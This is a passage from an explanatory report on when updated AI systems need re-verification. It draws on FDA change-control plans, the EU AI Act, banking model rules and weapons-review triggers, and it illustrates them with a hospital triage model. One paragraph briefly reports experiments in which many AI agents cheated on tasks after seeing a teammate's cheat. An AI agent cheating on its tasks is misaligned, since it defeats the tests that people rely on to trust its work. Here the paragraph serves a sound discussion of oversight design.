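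Some invented figures show how this could do harm. Suppose that 100 patients deteriorate on the ward, 60 from A's high-risk class and 40 from its low-risk class, and that C catches 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 57 + 32 = 89 patients. Now suppose the update moves 20 of the 60 into the low-risk class, where C's thresholds are looser. C then catches 38 + 48 = 86, so three more patients deteriorate without an alert, although A has improved and C has not changed. D could then release some of their beds too early. An update that moved patients the other way would make C catch more cases but raise more false alarms.

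To C's vendor, this would look like drift. In m(f, P), f is unchanged and P has shifted, but the shift happened because another company released new software, not because the patients changed. Schnurr notes that the EU's AI Act largely doesn't address how companies in such a chain should tell each other about modifications. The hospital may be the only party that knows all four systems are connected, so it should require notice of modifications in its contracts.

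The hospital can also run the new version of A alongside the old one on recent patients and count how many change class. It doesn't have to wait 30 days for outcomes to do this. If many patients change class, the hospital can have B and C tested on the new scores, or ask A's vendor to keep supplying them with the old score until their vendors have adapted B and C to the new one.

### When a vendor replaces the model

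A company that builds a product on another firm's language model usually can't keep using that model indefinitely, because requests to it fail once the provider retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of OpenAI's notice periods.

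If the triage product ran on such a model, repeating the original test would take about 170 days, including the label delay, so six months' notice would be just enough. With 60 days' notice, only patients from the first 30 days would have known outcomes by the deadline, giving about 86 true cases. At a measured sensitivity of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.96, so the test could not rule out a sensitivity below the regulator's minimum. A developer can avoid the wait by keeping a reserve of past cases with known outcomes, or avoid forced replacement by choosing a model whose parameters it can hold itself.

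Few developers seem to prepare for a model's retirement. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched code changes on GitHub to the retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, and about 40% of these late moves were repairs to something that had broken. Only 4.5% of programmers' descriptions of their changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether existing features still work). Some products failed without any visible error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Longer notice went with better preparation, and only 13% of moves were late for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. The sample is open-source software, and makers of certified products may be more careful.

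A replacement model can score better on average and still do worse on many individual tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. All nine comparisons contained both gains and losses. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics problems but did reliably worse on 6% of them.

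The same study shows how much the surrounding software matters. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking tolerated small differences in format. A human reader might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that one user's question may pass through separate prompts for a safety check, classification, search, answering and formatting, and that developers must re-validate each prompt when the model changes.

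Vendors may also change something without announcing it. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of an unannounced change in the vendor's infrastructure. Random variation could also explain a single failure, which is why Xu and Wu repeated each question 50 times.

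An older example shows how much swapping the model can matter. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes an agent that runs statistical tests on scientific hypotheses, with a target false-positive rate of 0.10. On one biology benchmark, the agent's false-positive rate was 0.082 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.780 with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. On a second benchmark, the rates were 0.103 and 0.230. The agent also detected more of the true effects with Haiku (0.835 against 0.580 on the biology benchmark), so a developer who tracked only successful detections would have taken the swap for an improvement. The paper compared models rather than testing a vendor's upgrade, and both models are now retired.

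Sun and colleagues, who cite this case, prove that a developer can make some swaps harmless by restricting what the model is able to decide. Suppose the model may only choose among a fixed set of analyses, each carried out by ordinary code. Whichever it chooses, the system can report a false positive only if at least one of those analyses would have done so. Therefore:

false-positive rate of the system ≤ probability that at least one allowed analysis gives a false positive

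The developer can measure the right-hand side once, without running a language model. In one example, two tests each had a false-positive rate near 0.05, and using the second whenever the first found nothing raised the rate to 0.0587. No model that chooses between the two tests can exceed that rate. A developer who needs 0.05 has to make the tests stricter. The method doesn't help when the product's output is free text.

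### Listing the certified configuration

A certificate should come with a list of everything that was in place during the tests. One way to compile the list is to try to reproduce a real output using only the list and the logs. If the result differs, something is missing from the list. If the system chooses its outputs at random, the comparison has to be between distributions of results over many runs.

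Schnurr sorts changes into four layers: the model; the surrounding system with its prompts, tools and data sources; the safeguards; and the organisation, including human oversight. These layers are useful for checking the list of components. For each component, the developer and the hospital name everyone who can change it, including outside companies, and decide how they will find out about changes and record them.

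They also classify each component as fixed, limited or free. Any change to a fixed component requires re-verification before use. A limited component may vary within the range that the certification tests covered. A component should be free only if tests with extreme values have shown that it can't push the system below its certified performance. The table shows how the list might look if the hospital added a language-model assistant to its triage model.

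| Component | Who can change it | Record of changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Developer or model vendor | Exact version, vendor notices | Fixed |
| System prompt, examples and model settings | Developer | Dated copy of every version | Fixed |
| Tools and filters | Developer, hospital IT staff, outside vendors | Version numbers, log of tool calls | Fixed |
| Decision cut-off | Hospital managers | Old and new value, name, date | Limited to the tested range |
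| Scores from other AI systems | Their vendors | Version of the sending system, weekly distribution of scores | Limited to the validated range |
| Retrieved documents | Clinical editors | Dated library, documents used for each output | Limited to approved documents |
| Stored memory | The assistant and its users | Log of every note written, used or deleted | Limited to one patient's stay |
| Choice of display language | Users | Session log | Free, if tests in every language agree |
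| Staff review of flags | Hospital managers | Dated procedure and staffing rules | Limited to tested procedures |

Marking everything as fixed would remove much of the reason for using a language model, although it would be simpler. The assistant has to read each new patient's notes, so at least part of its context must change. If its document library were frozen, it would keep recommending last year's protocol. If it had no memory, a nurse who corrected a mistake on Monday would have to correct it again on Tuesday.

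Freezing would also block corrections that arrive through the same channels as errors. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's unlabelled cheat, but only 18 of 84 cheated when an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team chat. A rule that stopped agents from reading each other's messages would have blocked the warning too.

Limiting the assistant's memory to one patient's stay prevents it from mixing up two patients' details, but it also makes the assistant forget useful facts about the ward, such as that a certain monitor reads low. The hospital can keep this knowledge if a staff member reviews the notes before they are deleted and adds the reliable ones to the approved documents. The assistant still learns from experience, but a person checks each change first, as with a planned update.

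## Getting future changes authorised in advance

The hospital's list marks the triage model's parameters as fixed, so the developer has to repeat the tests before releasing a retrained version. With a change plan, the developer doesn't also have to wait for a regulator each time, because the regulator approved the change and its tests along with the original product.

### The legal basis in the United States

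When the FDA suggested this idea in 2019, it said it might need new powers. Congress granted them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 515C removes the usual duty to file a new submission for a significant change that is consistent with a plan the agency has already approved or cleared. The agency can attach conditions, such as minimum performance for changed versions or a duty to report when a changed device doesn't work as intended. FDA staff said in a webinar that the section covers all types of device, with or without AI.

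The FDA calls the document a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. The agency published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final text in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 and now lists that version as final. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the reissue to August 18.

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the statute. But the FDA warns in its December 2024 text that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

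### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists what the manufacturer intends to change. The FDA wants a few specific, testable changes. The simplest is retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy. The manufacturer may also plan to add a new source of an existing input, such as another company's scanner, or to improve the device for a subgroup of its approved population once enough data on that subgroup exist. For each change, the manufacturer gives its reasons and the expected frequency, and states whether a person or the software will release the change and whether every site will get the same version. If sites will differ, the manufacturer has to name the local conditions that justify the differences.

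The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It first covers how the manufacturer will collect new cases, who will decide the right answer for each, and how the test cases will be kept from the developers. The FDA asks what happens if the manufacturer uses the same test cases more than once, because developers can learn from the results which adjustments raise the score. It also asks how the manufacturer would detect someone maliciously adding or deleting data.

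The protocol next covers retraining. The manufacturer names the parts of the software that may change, whether a few coefficients or the whole network, and says what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. A change to the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, needs its own justification.

For performance evaluation, the manufacturer fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with the original device as well as the latest version, since small losses could otherwise add up over a series of updates. It also checks abilities that the change was not meant to affect.

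In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of an intensive-care patient monitor wants to retrain its model to raise fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant fall in false alarms, while sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device. The margin is the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, but says a real plan should give specific criteria wherever possible.

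The protocol ends with the update procedure, which covers how new versions reach users, what users learn about them, and how the manufacturer will monitor the results. The FDA asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version. It also asks whether the manufacturer will run past patients' data through the new model, and tell patients and users if the results differ in a clinically important way.

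The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Suppose a plan for the triage model lets the developer add a blood test as an input and, separately, retrain the model for patients over 75. Each change might pass on its own. But if doctors seldom order that blood test for older patients, a model that relies on it could lose much of the improvement from retraining.

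### What a plan can't cover, and what happens after a failure

Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its approved indications too. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer can extend software that assesses skin lesions to new smartphones if their cameras meet a specification in the plan. It can't switch the software to a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention, or offer it directly to patients when the FDA authorised it for healthcare providers. In a further example, a program that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays can't be changed to detect collapsed lungs, even if it detects them as well as it checks tubes.

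The same limit applies to the patient monitor's manufacturer. In one scenario, the retrained model can unexpectedly predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but must file a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

A change listed in the plan can still fall outside it if the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan's protocol. The maker of some ventilator software had planned to retrain its model for a particular group of patients, but then had to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The FDA again calls for a new submission. This seems strict but sensible, because a manufacturer who can choose a new reference standard after seeing the data can get almost any version to pass.

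If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The FDA allows a repeat test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital data export that left out a week of laboratory results. A repeat is reasonable in that case, but a motivated manufacturer can usually find some fault in a failed test, and every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. A good plan therefore states in advance which faults justify a repeat.

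Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also reports in its summary of the August 2025 text. Proposing a plan carries little risk for the manufacturer, though, because if the FDA finds the plan inadequate, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the agency can still authorise the device.

### Automatic updates and the use of plans so far

The FDA's guidance includes changes that software makes automatically, which the agency also calls "continuous learning". A plan could therefore authorise online learning. The agency promises only to "consider" such plans and notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the automatic updates, which would make this bounded online learning. However, for all six hypothetical devices in the guidance, the manufacturer makes and tests the change before releasing it.

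When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were still locked. The FDA had already reviewed a number of submissions containing plans, mostly for machine-learning devices. If Healthcare Dive was right, any plans then in force covered only planned updates.

A count of authorised plans would overstate how much devices change, because a manufacturer is allowed to obtain a plan and never use it. The 2% figure that González and colleagues cite suggests that few manufacturers updated their models before plans existed, and a manufacturer with a plan still has to pay for new data. A hospital considering a device can learn more from its public summary. The FDA recommends that the summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance that each change must reach. The hospital can then ask the manufacturer which of those changes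 it has made.

### Why a later device is compared with the original version

Many medical devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If the predicate has a change plan, the version on sale may differ from the one the FDA cleared. Section 515C requires manufacturers to compare their device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

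Otherwise, a chain of comparisons could lower the standard. Suppose updates have lowered the triage model's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87, still above the minimum in its plan. A rival using the current version as a predicate would need to match only 0.87. The rival's model might then fall to 0.84 under its own plan, and a third company could use that version as its predicate. With the original as the predicate, both companies have to match 0.90.

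The rule has a drawback when updates improve a device. If the updates had raised sensitivity to 0.93, a rival device would still have to match only 0.90, even though hospitals could already buy a better one.

A changed version can become a predicate once it has been through its own 510(k) review. This may be a weak point, because the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether earlier changes under the plan were adequate. It does ask for a summary of those changes and needs to know how the device now performs. If the manufacturer included the 0.87 version in an unrelated submission, a reviewer would have to notice that its performance had fallen. Manufacturers could make the drop easy to see by reporting how the original version performs on the same recent patients.

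### The European rule

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider, the company responsible for the system, did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new one.

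Article 43(4) also applies to systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr reads this as covering online learning from users' behaviour, provided the changes stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, which lets a manufacturer reassessing a changed product skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This helps a provider who has replaced an output filter more than one who has retrained the model, because retraining can alter the model's response to almost any input.

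The largest difference from the American system is who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews it before authorising it, whereas providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment. A change can then count as determined in advance even if nobody outside the company has seen the plan. Schnurr notes that a provider can choose strategically how broadly to define its initial assessment, because that scope determines how much re-assessment each party will have to do later.

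For systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) also requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose the triage model flags 90 patients who would deteriorate without early treatment, and early treatment prevents 30 of them from deteriorating. The hospital's records then show those 30 flags as false alarms. A model that retrains on these records learns to classify such patients as low-risk and may stop flagging them. The developer can reduce the problem by recording which patients received early treatment and analysing them separately.

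These rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act to delay them, on the grounds that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Annex III, as enacted in 2024, also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so the triage model's developer should prepare for the earlier date.

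The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and lists them among its planned documents in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. Until they are published, a provider writing a change plan has the legal definition to work from but no official examples.

Japan's IDATEN scheme for medical devices took effect in 2020. A manufacturer asks the authorities to confirm a plan for later changes, and can then make a planned change after notifying them, without applying for a new approval. The FDA generally expects the manufacturer only to document each change in its own records. Japan's notifications therefore give the regulator a running list of the versions in use, but they require some extra paperwork.

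### Testing the European rule on a recruitment tool

Schnurr applies the EU's definition of substantial modification to an invented retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, so the rules apply. The retailer then starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't anticipate them. Schnurr also describes smaller changes, but mostly doesn't say whether they would count.

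In one, the personnel department periodically retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Suppose the tool shortlisted 62% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women at the initial assessment, and 66% and 55% after retraining. The gap has grown from 2 points to 11, though overall accuracy may have barely changed. If the provider's plan set a limit of 5 points, the new version exceeds it and can't be used under the plan. If the plan said only "periodic retraining", the provider foresaw the retraining but not its effect. Article 43(4) refers to changes in performance as well as in the system, so such a vague plan should not be enough.

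The retailer, not the vendor, did this retraining. If the modification is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider of the new system under Article 25 and must have it assessed. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor. A retailer's personnel department is unlikely to know it has these duties, so the vendor's contract should specify who may retrain the tool and within what limits.

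The vendor expected customers such as the department to change the cut-off and the scoring weights on its configuration page, but it may not have assessed every combination. A change within the range that the vendor tested is a planned change, but putting all the weight on a single criterion probably isn't. The vendor can keep customers' changes within the plan by making the page reject values outside the tested range.

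The hardest case is when a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its tool with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. The allowance for systems that continue to learn fits this case badly because the change comes from replacing the model, not from learning. The vendor would have to show that it planned the replacement in the initial assessment. It can easily foresee that its supplier will retire the old model, but not how an unreleased successor will behave. The best reading is that a replacement is substantial unless the initial assessment specified tests that any successor must pass and the new model passed them.

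The retailer might also use the tool for every job it advertises, without changing the tool itself. Schnurr asks for guidance on changes like this, which widen a purpose within one listed use. The tool was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, so using it on accountants looks like a change of purpose. The original tests also provide no evidence about accountants.

Many small changes can have the same effect as a large one. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules on updates, though this proposal would add to their work. Comparing each new version with the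 original, as the FDA recommends, would catch much of this build-up without a separate procedure.

### Does a plan authorise versions that nobody has seen?

Critics of change plans can object that the regulator is approving products that don't exist yet. When it certified the triage model, it examined the results of one set of parameters. With a plan, it accepts a series of later versions, and the manufacturer, which has paid to develop them, decides whether each one passes.

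Defenders can reply that regulators have always certified models on test results, not by reading their parameters. If a test was good enough for the first version, the same test with the same pass mark should be good enough for the second.

A good test for this purpose should compare the new version directly with the one it would replace, on sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors shouldn't know which version produced which output, and the team should set the criteria for acceptance and for rollback (a return to the earlier version) in advance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes these conditions in a discussion of AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems. It also warns that a sealed set stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions.

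The same paper cites evidence that criteria can miss serious harm. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points, as measured by an AI judge, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The new prompt would have passed under a plan that measured only overconfidence. In another study, AI judges could hardly tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, so a pass from such a judge is almost no evidence that nothing was omitted, even if the pass mark is high.

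In the regulator's first review, a reviewer can also ask about an odd result even if it meets every listed criterion. Under a plan, the company might be the only one to look at the results of later versions.

The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for narrow plans. If a developer retrains the same kind of model on the same kind of patients, the original test was built to measure most of the likely failures. But a different architecture or a new underlying model can fail in ways nobody thought to test. The FDA similarly says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

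A regulator could check whether a plan's criteria are strong enough by asking the manufacturer to produce deliberately bad versions of the system, such as one trained without patients over 75. If a bad version passes, the plan needs better tests or a narrower list of changes. The regulator could also have an outside body hold the sealed cases and report the results, so that the manufacturer doesn't assess its own system.

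### A short plan for the triage model

A plan for the single hospital could fit on a page. It would divide the patients from six months, including 520 true cases, between testing and training.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Retraining the existing model on new adult emergency patients, with the same inputs, and resetting the cut-off to suit. At most one release every six months. |
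| Changes not allowed | Use on children, new inputs, a different type of model, a different prediction, or any release without a person's decision. |
| Data | On arrival, software assigns 10 of every 13 patients at random to a sealed test set, which gives about 400 true cases. The rest are for training. Right answers come from hospital records after 30 days. |
| Retraining | The developer uses the old training data, the new training cases and the test cases from earlier rounds. Each test set serves for one release decision only. |
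| Acceptance criteria | The new version flags at least 354 of 400 true cases. Specificity is at least 0.84. The new version catches at most 8 fewer true cases than either the original or the current version, and at most 4 fewer among patients over 75. |
| After a failure | The developer records the result and the hospital keeps the current version. A repeat test is allowed only for data faults listed in the plan. |
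| Release | A named doctor reviews the results and decides. Staff receive a note on what has changed, and the previous version stays installed. |
| Impact assessment | Early treatment can make true cases look like false alarms. Gains among younger patients can hide losses among older ones. |

The pass mark of 354 comes from the regulator's minimum. It corresponds to a measured sensitivity of 0.885, and with 400 cases the 95% confidence interval then starts at about 0.85. A version whose true sensitivity is only 0.85 has about a 3% chance of reaching 354. A version as good as the certified one, with a true sensitivity of 0.90, still has about a 14% chance of failing on this criterion alone. A lower pass mark would reject fewer good updates but let through more bad ones.

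The specificity criterion allows the model to raise at most 10 more false alarms a week than the certified version. The comparisons with earlier versions are weaker, because a difference of 8 cases in 400 can easily arise by chance. About 133 of the true cases are in patients over 75, so a limit of 4 will catch only fairly large losses in that group. A manufacturer that pools patients from several hospitals could set tighter limits.

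Sealing ten of every 13 patients for testing leaves only 120 new true cases for the first retraining. From the second update onwards, the developer can also train on the 400 cases from the previous test, which are no longer needed for testing once the hospital has decided on that release. Sealing therefore delays the use of these cases in training by six months, but no data is lost.

The plan permits a new version every six months but doesn't require one. If new laboratory equipment changed the patients' readings in the third week, the hospital could keep using the current model without breaking the plan's terms. The hospital needs separate rules for when to retest the model.

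## Setting the triggers for re-verification

A trigger is a stated event or measurement that requires someone to re-verify a system. Without triggers, the hospital would retest its triage model only when someone happened to worry about it. Rule-makers use five kinds: a change to the system, a measured fall in performance, a change of use or population, elapsed time, and a set amount of further training. Each misses problems that another would detect, so most rules combine several.

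### A change to the system

Requiring new tests after every change would overwhelm the testers, so rule-makers have to specify which changes require them. For road vehicles, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), leaves much of this judgement to the manufacturer. Before a software update, the manufacturer must consider whether the approval documents need new entries, whether the old test results no longer cover the modified vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its type approval.

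Whether the old test results still cover the product is a good criterion for re-verification in any field, because it depends on the evidence rather than the size of the change. A one-line correction to braking software can invalidate a test result, while a large new entertainment feature may affect none. But the manufacturer saves money if it concludes that the old results still apply, so the regulation requires a record of each update's purpose, the approved systems it affects, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

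The regulation also uses software identification numbers to link the software in a vehicle to its approvals. The *UN R156* entry in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, records the adoption of a new series of amendments by 42 votes to none. According to an interpretation document on GlobalAutoRegs, the amended rule requires a separate number for each type approval assessed during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

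The EU is considering a similar approach to cybersecurity. Schnurr describes draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act that calls for checking whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

The American rule for weapons covers more changes. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" after its initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers look for new operating states, which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new or revised state. If the way the system moves between states has changed, the whole system may need testing.

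The clause on re-testing doesn't mention machine learning, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that a change in operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would send the system back for testing. The definition of operating state is broad enough to cover learning, since a model's parameters form a vector. But it also fits an ordinary mode such as "searching" or "returning to base", and if it covers only such modes, a model could learn a great deal without entering a new state.

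AFCEA's *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an opinion article from an association for military communications and electronics, argues that the directive leaves out machine learning because it requires extensive testing after any software change. The objection is fair for online learning but not for planned updates. The directive also requires tests to confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so it allows for retraining.

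If the triage model learned from every patient, it would update about 1,020 times a week, or 53,000 times a year. The developer would have to re-test it after each of those updates if every change triggered a re-test, but never if only new releases did, because the developer never releases anything. A useful trigger for such a system has to depend on how large the change is.

### Thresholds for the size of a change

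European banking law has used numerical thresholds for more than a decade. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate the risk of its loans. It uses these estimates to calculate its risk-weighted exposures, which determine how much capital it must hold. A bank therefore gains from any model change that makes its loans look safer.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these credit models by their effect:

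| Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposures | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of 1.5% across the whole banking group, or of 15% for the loans that the model covers | Get permission first |
| A fall of 5% for the loans that the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Any smaller effect | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

The regulation also lists changes that need permission or advance notice whatever their effect. If in doubt, the bank must choose the stricter category.

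These thresholds count only falls, the changes a bank might be tempted to make. A hospital could likewise treat a loss of sensitivity more strictly than a gain. But a total can hide changes that cancel out. If a new model rates half the borrowers as safer and half as riskier, risk-weighted exposures may hardly move, although nearly every borrower's rating has changed. For market-risk models, which cover losses from trading, the same regulation counted changes in either direction. Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2025) reports that a separate regulation on changes to banks' alternative internal models took effect on 3 November 2025.

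The European Banking Authority (EBA) proposes keeping the thresholds in the table but shortening the list of changes that need permission whatever their effect (*Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*, 2026). Switching from a simple linear model to a neural network would still need permission, but recalibrating a model after improving its data would normally need only two months' notice.

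The EBA's reason is that requests for permission had left supervisors less time to investigate emerging risks, and banks waited too long to introduce better models. A trigger that fires too often can therefore reduce safety. According to a cover note in the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), the EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March. The Commission must endorse the draft before it can replace the current text.

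The draft also clarifies what counts as a change. A bank changes its model if it recalibrates it on new data, even if the data are the only reason, but not if it merely runs the approved model on this month's loans. In the notation m(f, P), the bank has to report a new f but not a new P. An online learner blurs this distinction because it uses each new case both to make a prediction and to adjust its parameters. Each adjustment would count as a change, but almost all would have an effect far below 5%, so the supervisor would hear about thousands of them together, up to a year later.

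Under the draft, a bank must also give notice before it makes its own validation tests more lenient, for example by removing a test without replacing it or by lowering a pass mark. It can report stricter tests afterwards. This rule is worth copying elsewhere, because without it a hospital could most easily avoid a re-test by relaxing the threshold that requires one.

### Legal review of weapons that learn

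A change to a weapon can also reopen the question of whether it is lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't address whether a weapon that learns in use becomes "new" again.

The argument for a single review is that reviewers assess the whole design, including its capacity to learn. If they have considered everything the weapon could learn to do, later learning gives them nothing new to judge. Others could argue for a fresh review because legality depends on facts that learning can change, such as how reliably the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and the reviewers' evidence comes from tests of an earlier version. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews gives some support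 for a fresh review, because it covers weapons that a state modifies after their first review. But a state still has to decide whether learning is a modification.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous weapons. The word "intended" fits a planned update better than a change the weapon learns on its own. The directive separately requires senior officials to approve a variant again if its algorithms differ enough from the approved version to fall outside the original approval.

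A single legal review seems defensible only if the reviewers limit what the weapon may learn and somebody checks that it stays within those limits. If a re-test shows that the weapon now makes more of the errors the reviewers considered, they should review it again, whether or not anybody calls the learning a modification.

### A measured fall in performance

A fall in performance can reveal a problem even when nobody knows its cause, which might be a new scanner or a change in how doctors record a diagnosis. But the fall will only be noticed if somebody is measuring the right thing, and by then some of the harm has already happened.

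General rules seldom set a number for this trigger, because the acceptable loss depends on the product. The US Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled military systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), instead requires each programme manager to write criteria that trigger new tests after a system enters service. Test plans must state when, how and how often models are trained, and testers must make it possible to detect data drift in time. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

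These military rules may change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the defence secretary ordered a new policy on AI vendors on 9 January 2026, and that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

For the triage model, the hospital can work out a threshold from the certificate. In 13 weeks the hospital sees 260 true cases, and at a sensitivity of 0.90 the model should flag about 234. Suppose the hospital requires a re-test if the model flags fewer than 226. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one 13-week period in 25. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.85, the hospital would re-test in nearly four periods out of five. Raising the threshold would detect more real falls but also cause more false alarms.

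This calculation assumes that one model produced all 260 results. Suppose instead that an online learner's sensitivity fell steadily from 0.90 to 0.80 during the quarter. The hospital would measure the average, about 0.85. It would also have to wait another 30 days for the last outcomes, and by then, at the same rate of decline, the model's sensitivity would be about 0.77. The trigger would probably fire, but the measured figure would badly understate the decline.

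### A change of use or population

Some changes of use are easy to see because they are deliberate. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if a weapon's missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Including countermeasures is useful because an enemy can make old test results irrelevant even if nobody has changed the weapon.

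Under the EBA draft, a bank that wants to use a model on additional loans needs permission unless it can show that the model's data represent those loans. Even then, it needs permission if the additional loans are large enough in total. If a model covers loans with risk-weighted exposures of €10 billion, the limit is 15% of that, or €1.5 billion. Scaling the trigger this way is sensible because a model that works badly on new loans does more damage if there are many of them.

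A rule triggered by decisions will miss a gradual change. The EBA draft doesn't count new lending as an extension if the bank already rates loans of that type with its own models, even though the borrowers may slowly change. The triage model's certificate has the same weakness. If a nursing home opens nearby, the patients may become older, but the hospital is still using the model on adult emergency patients, as the certificate allows.

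The hospital can instead put a threshold on the mix of patients. If s is the share of true cases who are over 75, the detection rates in the earlier example (95% for younger patients and 80% for older ones) give:

overall sensitivity = 0.95(1 − s) + 0.80s = 0.95 − 0.15s

At certification, s was one third, and sensitivity reaches the regulator's minimum when s is two thirds. A trigger at one half, where sensitivity is 0.875, would leave some time to act. The hospital can also watch for an early rise in older arrivals without waiting for outcomes.

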